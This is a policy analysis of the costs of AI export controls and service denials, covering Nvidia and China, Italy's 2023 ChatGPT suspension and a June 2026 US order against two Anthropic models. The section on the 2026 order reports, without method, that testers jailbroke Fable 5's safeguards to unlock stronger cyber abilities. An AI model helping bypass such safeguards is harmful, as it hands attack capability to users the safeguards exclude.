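Nvidia had the most to lose in China, but denial evidently did not leave it short of money for research. In the quarter to July 2026 its revenue was $96.2 billion, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier, and it forecast $108 billion for the next quarter without assuming any sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Nvidia (2026) also reported spending $7.05 billion on research and development, up 64 per cent in a year. In the same three months it returned about $26 billion to shareholders, nearly four times its research spending.

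Nvidia might have earned even more with China open, so these results do not prove that the control cost it nothing. Huang has described China as a $50 billion market. When BIS restricted rented chips in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

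Her answer is plausible while demand exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell chips barred from China to other waiting buyers and lose very little. The H20 was different because Nvidia had designed it for China, and few other customers wanted it. Much of the loss in 2025 therefore came from how suddenly the licence requirement was imposed, which left the company with stock it could not sell. If the AI boom fades, other buyers will no longer be waiting, and each sale lost in China will cost Nvidia much more.

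Other chipmakers have not visibly cut their research either. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patent filings and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm. But figures for large companies during a boom could hide damage to smaller ones. *Collateral Damage*, from the same Washington think tank, makes the opposing case, arguing that customers outside China may avoid American suppliers for fear of future restrictions, which would not show in research budgets for some time.

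### An estimate that assumes the link

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, wants the United States to keep chip controls to a minimum. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) estimates that American chip companies would lose about $77 billion in the first year if they could sell nothing to China. They would then spend about $14 billion less on research and employ over 80,000 fewer people. ITIF says this scenario is hypothetical. The $77 billion is everything these companies sold in China in 2024, including memory chips and the simple components in cars and household goods, so the estimates cover far more than the sales affected by AI controls.

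ITIF calculates the fall in research by assuming that American chip companies would keep spending 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research, as they did in 2024, so every lost dollar of revenue removes about 18 cents of research. Nvidia's research spending has not followed its revenue that closely. It fell from 9.2 to 7.3 per cent of revenue in the year to July 2026 because sales grew faster than the research budget. In ITIF's model, American firms also cannot sell the chips to anyone else.

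In another respect, ITIF's estimate may be too low. In its mildest scenario, Washington bars sales only to Chinese companies on a restricted list, and the whole American chip industry loses $7.7 billion a year. Nvidia alone expected to lose more than that on its H20 chip in one quarter.

ITIF estimates that only $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales would go to companies in mainland China, and that South Korean firms would gain more than twice as much. This complicates the usual warning that export controls shift sales to Chinese chipmakers. However, ITIF divided the lost sales among other countries according to their existing market shares, and Chinese chipmakers would get far more than their existing share if their government steered orders to them. ITIF also assumed that Washington would not use its power to restrict foreign chips made with American technology, although it already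 does so for AI chips.

### Suppliers that lost a listed customer

The effects of earlier controls on suppliers are better documented. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had placed on its lists of restricted buyers. Huawei, listed in 2019, is the best-known of these customers. The study matched the lists to a database of customers and suppliers and found 250 listings between 2010 and 2022 that affected 156 publicly traded American suppliers.

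They estimated the damage with an event study. They predicted each supplier's share price from the movements of the market and similar shares, and compared this with the actual price from ten days before the listing to twenty days after. They attribute the difference, called the abnormal return, to the news. It averaged minus 2.5 per cent, a loss of $857 million per supplier and about $130 billion across all suppliers.

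Crosignani and colleagues then followed the companies for three years, comparing them with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had not lost a customer this way. Revenue, profits and employment fell at the affected suppliers, but investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers at home or in allied countries. They also pulled back from unlisted Chinese companies, ending 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than they otherwise would have and taking on far fewer new Chinese customers. The researchers suspect that suppliers feared an unlisted customer might resell their goods to a listed one, or be listed next. So some of the civilian harm fell on Chinese buyers whom the US government had not accused of anything.

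The $130 billion reflects investors' revised guess about all future profits, so it is not comparable with a year's lost sales. It is also a total for listings made over twelve years, and investors can overreact in a month. Nearly all the listings came before the control on AI chips, which restricts a type of product regardless of who in China wants to buy it. The study is still a good guide to what a control costs a supplier in ordinary times. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that governments should pair such controls with policies that create domestic demand for the same products. The investment boom has created that demand for AI chips without much help from policy, which may be why Nvidia has escaped the losses that earlier suppliers suffered.

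None of these estimates includes losses to users in China, such as a hospital or retailer that rents slower computers or waits longer for a better model.

### Whether denial helped China catch up

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the chip controls backfired. In their view, the shortage forced Chinese developers to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI, which the developers then gave away as open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are now at or near the frontier, so three years of restrictions narrowed the gap they were meant to preserve.

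Their main figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through a single account. OpenRouter measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models.

A rise of this size shows that many programmers who can choose freely now find Chinese models good enough for much of their work, but not that these models are as capable as the best American ones. The figures cover OpenRouter users, who have gone looking for alternatives, and leave out ChatGPT users and large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because a programmer may send a million routine requests to a cheap model and keep a few hard problems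 for an expensive one.

The share is even weaker evidence of the chip controls' effects. Programmers outside China could still use American models during most of this period, so lack of access did not drive them to Chinese ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument depends on a longer chain of causes, in which scarce chips led Chinese developers to make efficient models, and efficiency and free downloads then attracted users. Scarcity plausibly encouraged efficiency, but a developer with plenty of chips also wants to cut its costs, and a company trying to win customers from established rivals has good reason to give its product away.

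A better measure of capability is lag, the time between an American model reaching a given score on a test and the first Chinese or open-weight model matching it. Lag has its own weaknesses. If the best models already score close to full marks on a test, the followers will seem closer than they are. A developer may also train its model specifically for well-known tests, or keep its best model private for months. And the lag for open-weight models is not exactly the lag for China, since American companies publish some open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of their models closed.

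Even a perfect measure of the lag would not show whether the controls worked, because no one can observe what the lag would have been without them. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and would have been three months behind without the controls. The controls have then added five months to the lag. But if the lag was twelve months before the controls began, it has still shrunk. Graylin and Rosenwasser may be right that the lag narrowed, but they would still have to show that it would have stayed wider if Nvidia had been free to sell.

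The controls also leaked. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy. Huang, whom Nvidia's board had by then rehired, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. If developers trained some of the best Chinese models on smuggled chips, the controls failed to keep the chips out, but the models are poor evidence that China has learned to do without them.

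Smuggling also suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good enough or plentiful enough, since few companies would take the legal risk for something they could buy at home. Demand for rented chips in South-East Asia suggests the same. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said that the November 2026 rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China". EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai may put off its next major model from November to 2027, and that Moonshot may double the time between major releases to a year or more. These delays are only possible, were reported within two weeks of the new rule, and could have other causes. But together, the smuggling, rentals and complaints make a good case that a chip shortage still holds Chinese developers back.

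Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile attracted plenty of money. Moore Threads raised $1.13 billion when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and its shares rose by 500 per cent. Cambricon's shares had risen 144 per cent in a year. Investors expected these companies to sell a lot of chips, but a share price does not show how many chips a company can make or how well they work. Graylin and Rosenwasser acknowledge that the H200 is better than the domestic chips available to Chinese developers.

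Huang uses the same argument to support selling chips to China. In December 2026 he told Congress that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026), and he has long argued that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology. Nvidia would profit from these sales, but the argument is still worth answering. The H200 is the closest test of it. Washington offered a better chip than any Chinese company could supply, and Beijing held most of the shipments in Hong Kong.

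One explanation is that the controls had already made China wary of relying on American chips, since a government that has been cut off once will give up a good deal to avoid being cut off again. Another is that China would have protected its chipmakers anyway. It had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. Both are probably true to some extent. Either way, American sales can no longer do much to keep China dependent, because Beijing decides how many chips come in.

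## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT suspension and later evidence on what users would lose

The estimates for the chip controls leave out users' losses, which are hard to measure because researchers rarely have a similar group that kept access for comparison. Italy's suspension happened to provide one. For four weeks in the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy but not in neighbouring countries, and economists used the difference to estimate what its users lost.

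### The order and how service resumed

On 20 March 2023 a fault at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. In a statement reprinted by VareseNews (2023), the authority cited the leak and said OpenAI had failed to tell people it was collecting their data. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for using the data to train its models.

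The order restricted data processing, and OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales if it did not comply. Within days, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini called for ChatGPT's return because young people, companies and start-ups were using it for work.

OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. It had to publish a privacy notice, give people ways to correct false information about themselves and to object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

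The authority suspended ChatGPT to make one supplier, OpenAI, change its privacy practices, not because it objected to what ChatGPT could do. OpenAI could end the suspension by adding some notices and online forms. Buyers of enrichment plants or advanced chips have rarely been able to get restrictions lifted so easily. The suspension's brevity is therefore weak evidence that a government could not keep a dangerous model off the market for longer.

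The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never considered whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. In early 2025, the authority again used its power to restrict data processing, limiting what two Chinese companies could do with the data of Italians who used the chatbot DeepSeek (Garante Privacy, 2026).

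### What Italian software developers lost

Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It records the time of every public action, and many users state where they live.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. On a normal day, about 2.4 per cent of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, meaning a finished version of a program that others can download. On the first two working days of the ban, the figure for Italians was 1.2 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. This is the source of the paper's best-known result, that Italian developers' output fell by half. Roughly 960 Italians in the sample listed an organisation, so the fall amounts to about 23 missing releases,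 if each made no more than one a day. The fall appeared only among these users, other measures of output showed no clear change, and releases were back to normal from the third working day.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that developers had spent those two days getting round the block. Italians' Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a computer appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, rose by about 9 per cent over the week.

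Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They added Spain to the comparison and followed more than 36,000 developers for four working days before the ban and four after it began. They found no significant change in overall output. Experienced developers closed fewer "issues" (reported faults and requests). Less experienced developers, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been slowing these developers down with mistakes they could not spot, though the researchers could not rule out that it was simply a distraction.

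Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They counted new projects, code changes and proposed edits by developers in Italy, France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. This activity fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy during the ban. It fell by 15.2 per cent among the newest quarter of users, whose activity had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

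| | Developers compared | Period | Overall effect of the ban | Effect on newer developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | About 8,200 | Two weeks | Half as many releases for two days, among users listing an organisation | No clear pattern |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Eight working days | No significant change in output | Up about 10% for two days |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | 16 weeks | Activity down 6.4% | Activity down 15.2% |

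Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they estimate a fall of 7.9 per cent in the first week of the ban, when the 2024 paper found no overall decline. The difference in measures may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, so a drop from six changes to three would not show up. That could hide an overall fall, but it does not explain why beginners did better in one study and worse in the other, so the effect on beginners remains unsettled. As a measure of lost activity, the 6.4 per cent figure deserves somewhat more weight because it covers the whole ban and counts how much people did.

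The figure is also an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT, and GitHub does not record who used it. If one in four used it, the ban would have reduced each user's activity by about a quarter.

Researchers also disagree about which substitutes were available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that two rival chatbots, Claude and Google's Bard, were still accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard reached the European Union only in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe only in 2024. Both groups agree that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Activity fell by 5.2 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in projects written in languages it did not fully support. Copilot would produce that pattern if it partly replaced ChatGPT, but the difference is too small to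 distinguish from chance.

### Share prices and financial analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared 228 listed Italian companies with companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries elsewhere in Europe. Over the four weeks of the ban, shares in Italian firms in the industries where ChatGPT could help with the most tasks, such as information and professional services, did about 9 per cent worse than the comparison predicted.

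About half of that gap came from exposed firms elsewhere in Europe, which outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7 per cent. Within Italy, exposed firms trailed less exposed ones by roughly 4 per cent. Small and young Italian firms also lagged, by about 7 per cent, which Bertomeu and colleagues take as a sign that ChatGPT had been helping them compete with larger rivals. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly, so multiplying the 9 per cent gap by the value of Italian business would not give a valid estimate of the national loss.

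The 9 per cent is also too large to be the value of four weeks' lost use. If a company's shares are worth fifteen times its annual profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce its value by about 0.5 per cent. Either investors were reacting to something bigger, such as the prospect of years of stricter regulation, or other news was moving the same shares. The share prices of exposed firms did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation.

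The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. Researchers compared analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the ban, the chance that an analyst in Italy issued a forecast in a given month fell by 10.9 percentage points relative to the foreign group. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reports that forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked as if AI had helped write them, which makes it more likely that losing ChatGPT was the cause. These analysts worked for financial firms and could have used a VPN, but evidently many did not.

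*A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) reports that Bertomeu criticised the authority for acting without consultation and wanted regulators to weigh costs and benefits first. The criticism has some merit, because the authority could have set its nine conditions in March and restricted the service only if OpenAI refused them. That might have secured the same changes without any loss to users, though perhaps more slowly.

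### How much larger the loss would be now

Italians lost access to ChatGPT four months after its release. By OpenAI's count, it had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023, seven months after the ban. In September 2026 OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users. The share of American firms that said they used AI also rose, from 18 per cent to 22 per cent in the eight months to July 2026, on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

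The tools have also improved since the test Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, in which 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. If beginners did better without ChatGPT in 2023, that benefit of a ban has probably shrunk.

But a similar order today would leave users with far more alternatives, including other companies' chatbots and open-weight models. In 2023, ChatGPT was almost the only chatbot of its kind in Italy. As a rough calculation, suppose that ten million Italians, an invented number, valued chatbots at $4.15 a day, the mean that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among Americans. Losing every chatbot for 28 days would cost them about $1.16 billion. If they lost only one, and the others gave them three-quarters of its value, the cost would be about $290 million. These figures exclude most of their employers' losses.

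The 2023 studies probably understate what users would lose in a complete cut-off. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses but kept ChatGPT running elsewhere, so anyone with a VPN could still reach it. A VPN would not help if the supplier withdrew a model everywhere. People have also got around geographical blocks in other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used a classifier to look for signs of ChatGPT in the abstracts of scientific preprints, and found them more often in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited than in countries where it was allowed. The classifier could not identify ChatGPT with certainty, and some scientists may have used other models, but the blocks evidently did not keep scientists away from AI.

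During a longer ban, users would find substitutes and the daily loss would fall, but they would also miss things they might have learned. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian developers took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the result is only weakly significant. Such a loss might affect a developer's work for years.

### Wide use and measured output

Heavy use of AI does not always produce much more finished work. In research described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, so the extra software may have had little value.

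By their figures, developers' activity would fall by up to 64 per cent if they lost these tools and went back to working as they had before, ten times the decline that Bonabi and colleagues measured in 2023. Releases would fall by only 23 per cent. An estimate of the loss from denial based on activity would therefore be nearly three times one based on releases, and if downloads are the better guide to value, even the smaller estimate is too high.

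Evidence from company profits is similar. McKinsey (2026) reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. These agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profits may not reflect every benefit, however, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers.

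Giving up AI suddenly can also cause a large loss even when adopting it brought only a small gain. A company that has cut its customer-service staff and relies on a chatbot may have saved only a little, but it cannot rehire and train people in a week. The loss depends heavily on how much warning the company gets and how easily it can switch to another model. The Italian studies provide little evidence of this, because few companies had reorganised their work around ChatGPT by March 2023. No one seems to have published a comparable measurement for the June 2026 order.

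## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's newest models. This went much further than the Italian authority's restriction, which covered one company's data processing in one country. By midnight nobody could use the models, including Americans. The US government withdrew the order 18 days later.

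Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of important software.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
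|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to a few trusted organisations |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreigners; Anthropic shuts it down for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still offline | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Government withdraws the controls | Government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Back online worldwide | Access restored |

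### How a nationality rule became a global shutdown

The order was a private letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It required a licence to send the two models to any country or to give any "foreign person" access to them, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received it at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, and it took effect at once.

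Export lawyers call this an is-informed letter. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item, without making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has often used them to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, and calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

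Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used its power over emerging technologies before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

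The law firm Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered only model weights, whereas Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over it. The regulation on military intelligence also lists particular countries, while Lutnick's letter applied worldwide. The November 2026 rule on rented chips raises a similar question about remote access.

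American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore had to find out which of its users were foreign, and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that people register for such a service with an email address and are not asked for their nationality. The service can detect roughly where a user is connecting from, but a VPN can disguise that, and an American can pass answers on to anyone. OpenAI had been able to satisfy the Italian authority by blocking Italian internet addresses because that order concerned people in Italy, but an internet address does not show a user's citizenship.

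The shutdown was global largely because the order left no time for anything narrower. With some weeks' notice, Anthropic could have checked passports as banks do, although many customers would have objected and business customers would have had to check their own employees. R Street's description of compliance as "completely impossible" is therefore too strong. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised AI companies and their customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they needed such checks. On 26 June, Lutnick avoided the problem of checking nationality by approving organisations by name and including their foreign employees.

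R Street also argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. But an online model is in one respect easier to deny than uranium or a chip, because its developer can switch it off everywhere in an evening and customers have no stock left to use. The problem in June was that nobody could quickly withhold Fable from the people the government was worried about while leaving it on for everyone else.

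The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures that put the foreign-born share of technical staff at leading AI companies at up to 70 per cent, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of a laboratory's engineers. The share locked out must be lower, because export law does not count naturalised citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. But Froman observes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that some of the people who built and maintained the models were foreign nationals. The order barred them for 18 days from Fable, whose safeguards the government wanted Anthropic to repair.

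### Two accounts of the same day

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reconstructs the hours before the order from anonymous sources on both sides. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told the White House that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was responding to a request for feedback. Officials asked the National Security Agency to review the findings and felt they had "proof".

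In three calls the next day, senior officials, including the treasury secretary, urged Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information. One official described the export controls as a "last resort" after hours of begging. Officials were baffled that Amodei would not take Fable offline to fix a known weakness, because they had heard him liken the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb.

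Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more serious version of the government's case. It reports that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If anyone with a Fable account could have obtained those abilities, the government had good reason to act quickly.

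People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. One told Politico that nobody had begged, and that the White House, without explaining the threat, had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Another said that officials had raised no objection to Fable in several conversations before its release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known.

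Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outside experts reached the same view, and the government has published no evidence against it. The public record therefore favours Anthropic on what Amazon's report showed. But officials may have known or feared something else. Froman mentions claims that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and that the order continued a quarrel over the Pentagon's use of Claude. *Did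 the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cites a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this, but such access would fit the fear of foreign military intelligence in Lutnick's letter better than a jailbreak that found minor flaws.

Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and on clear technical grounds. It complained that the government had given it neither.

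### What users and Anthropic lost

The loss was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, including Opus 4.8, which handled requests that Fable's safeguards blocked. Fable had also been available for only three days, so few companies could have reorganised their work around it. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this appears to include everyone who could have used it, and the company did not say how many did.

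As a rough estimate, suppose that 20 million people used Fable and that each lost 40 cents a day by going back to Opus 4.8. The 40 cents is about a tenth of the $4.15 a day at which Americans, on average, value the loss of every chatbot. The total over 18 days would be $144 million, compared with about $1.5 billion if the same people had lost every chatbot. The number of users and the one-tenth ratio are both invented, and a programmer who needed the best model available would have lost far more than 40 cents a day.

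Nobody appears to have published measurements of the order's effect on Anthropic's customers or revenue. Researchers used share prices to estimate what earlier controls cost American suppliers, but Anthropic was still private in June and had no public share price. Its investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to lose from a reputation for unreliability. Its immediate lost sales were probably modest because subscribers still had most of what they paid for and other customers could use an older model.

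One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The company had used Fable and has employees in Canada, so its case shows how the order could affect an American business with staff across the border. The lawsuit alone does not establish the size of any loss.

Computer security specialists made the most organised complaint. On 14 June Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and more than 80 others signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked the government to lift the order. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter argues that defenders need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers do, and that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. The signatories wanted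 any regulation of models to rely on scientific tests, be made democratically, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety required.

The signatories also wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many of them used other models for this work every day. This weakens the case for the order. It also weakens their complaint that the order had dangerously taken the best tools from defenders, who lost little if GPT-5.5 does the job nearly as well.

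Losing Mythos 5 probably did more harm to security than losing Fable 5. Fable's safeguards already blocked many cyber requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, so defenders who relied on Fable would often have been getting answers from the older model anyway. Mythos 5 had no close substitute, if Anthropic is right about its abilities. Cutting off its users also had less apparent benefit, because they were defenders Anthropic had vetted and the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. The government restored their access first.

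Stamos worried more about the future, telling Axios, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." A developer that fears another shutdown may prefer to block too much. Programmers were still affected after the order ended. When Fable returned, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. The company admitted that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, some of that work would go to Opus 4.8 in the near term.

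### Allies and the fear of a switch

Allied governments had more reason than individual users to be alarmed. The order treated Britain the same as China, even though the administration that issued it was trying to persuade other countries to build on American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the strategy behind its export programme was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers".

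Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call … for Europe". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just negotiated access to Mythos 5, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when its international partners could have the model, so allied defenders waited longer than American ones.

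India had less to lose immediately. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that Anthropic had been discussing access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview, with a handful of Indian organisations but had not yet provided it. The order still raised doubts in India about relying on AI that a foreign government could cut off. At a summit there in February, an American official had offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy" in AI.

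The Japanese AI company Sakana responded to the order by advertising its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

None of this was a break with Washington. On 17 June, while his models were still offline, Amodei had lunch with the leaders of the G7, which includes Canada and Japan, at their summit in France. There he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set rules for the most advanced AI. The German Marshall Fund also found that American and European cybersecurity specialists still trusted each other, which it credits to years of joint work against state-sponsored attacks.

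### Did the order create rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser believe the order produced new competition within days. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 13 June, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser also include Sakana's model and write that "none of this was coincidence."

But Z.ai must have begun work on GLM-5.2 well before Lutnick wrote his letter, because no developer can build such a model overnight. Rio's model took less work, since the city started from Qwen, a family of open-weight models made by Alibaba, but it would be surprising if officials had conceived, trained and published it in two days. Sakana's slogan may well have been a response to the order, and Z.ai may have hurried its release or changed its advertising. Such marketing changes are easy to make, and they do not show that the order caused anyone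 to build a rival model.

Their other examples have the same weakness. They point out that national AI models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on Qwen, but the move towards Chinese open-weight models was already under way in June, so the June order cannot have caused it. The German Marshall Fund mentions that French and German intelligence agencies were replacing software from the American company Palantir with a European alternative. That too fits a longer search for independence, since agencies seldom choose such a supplier in a few weeks.

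Evidence of induced substitution would have to show that customers changed their behaviour after 12 June, for example by moving work from Claude to another model and keeping it there once Fable returned. Published commentary on the order contains no figures showing this. A company could also sensibly sign up a second supplier while still using the first, which would hardly affect Anthropic's sales.

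### Kerry's comparison with Snowden

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, gives a historical reason to expect lasting harm. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance. One slide showed the logos of several American internet companies, and early reports wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly into their central servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, and people everywhere else understood that it did apply to them.

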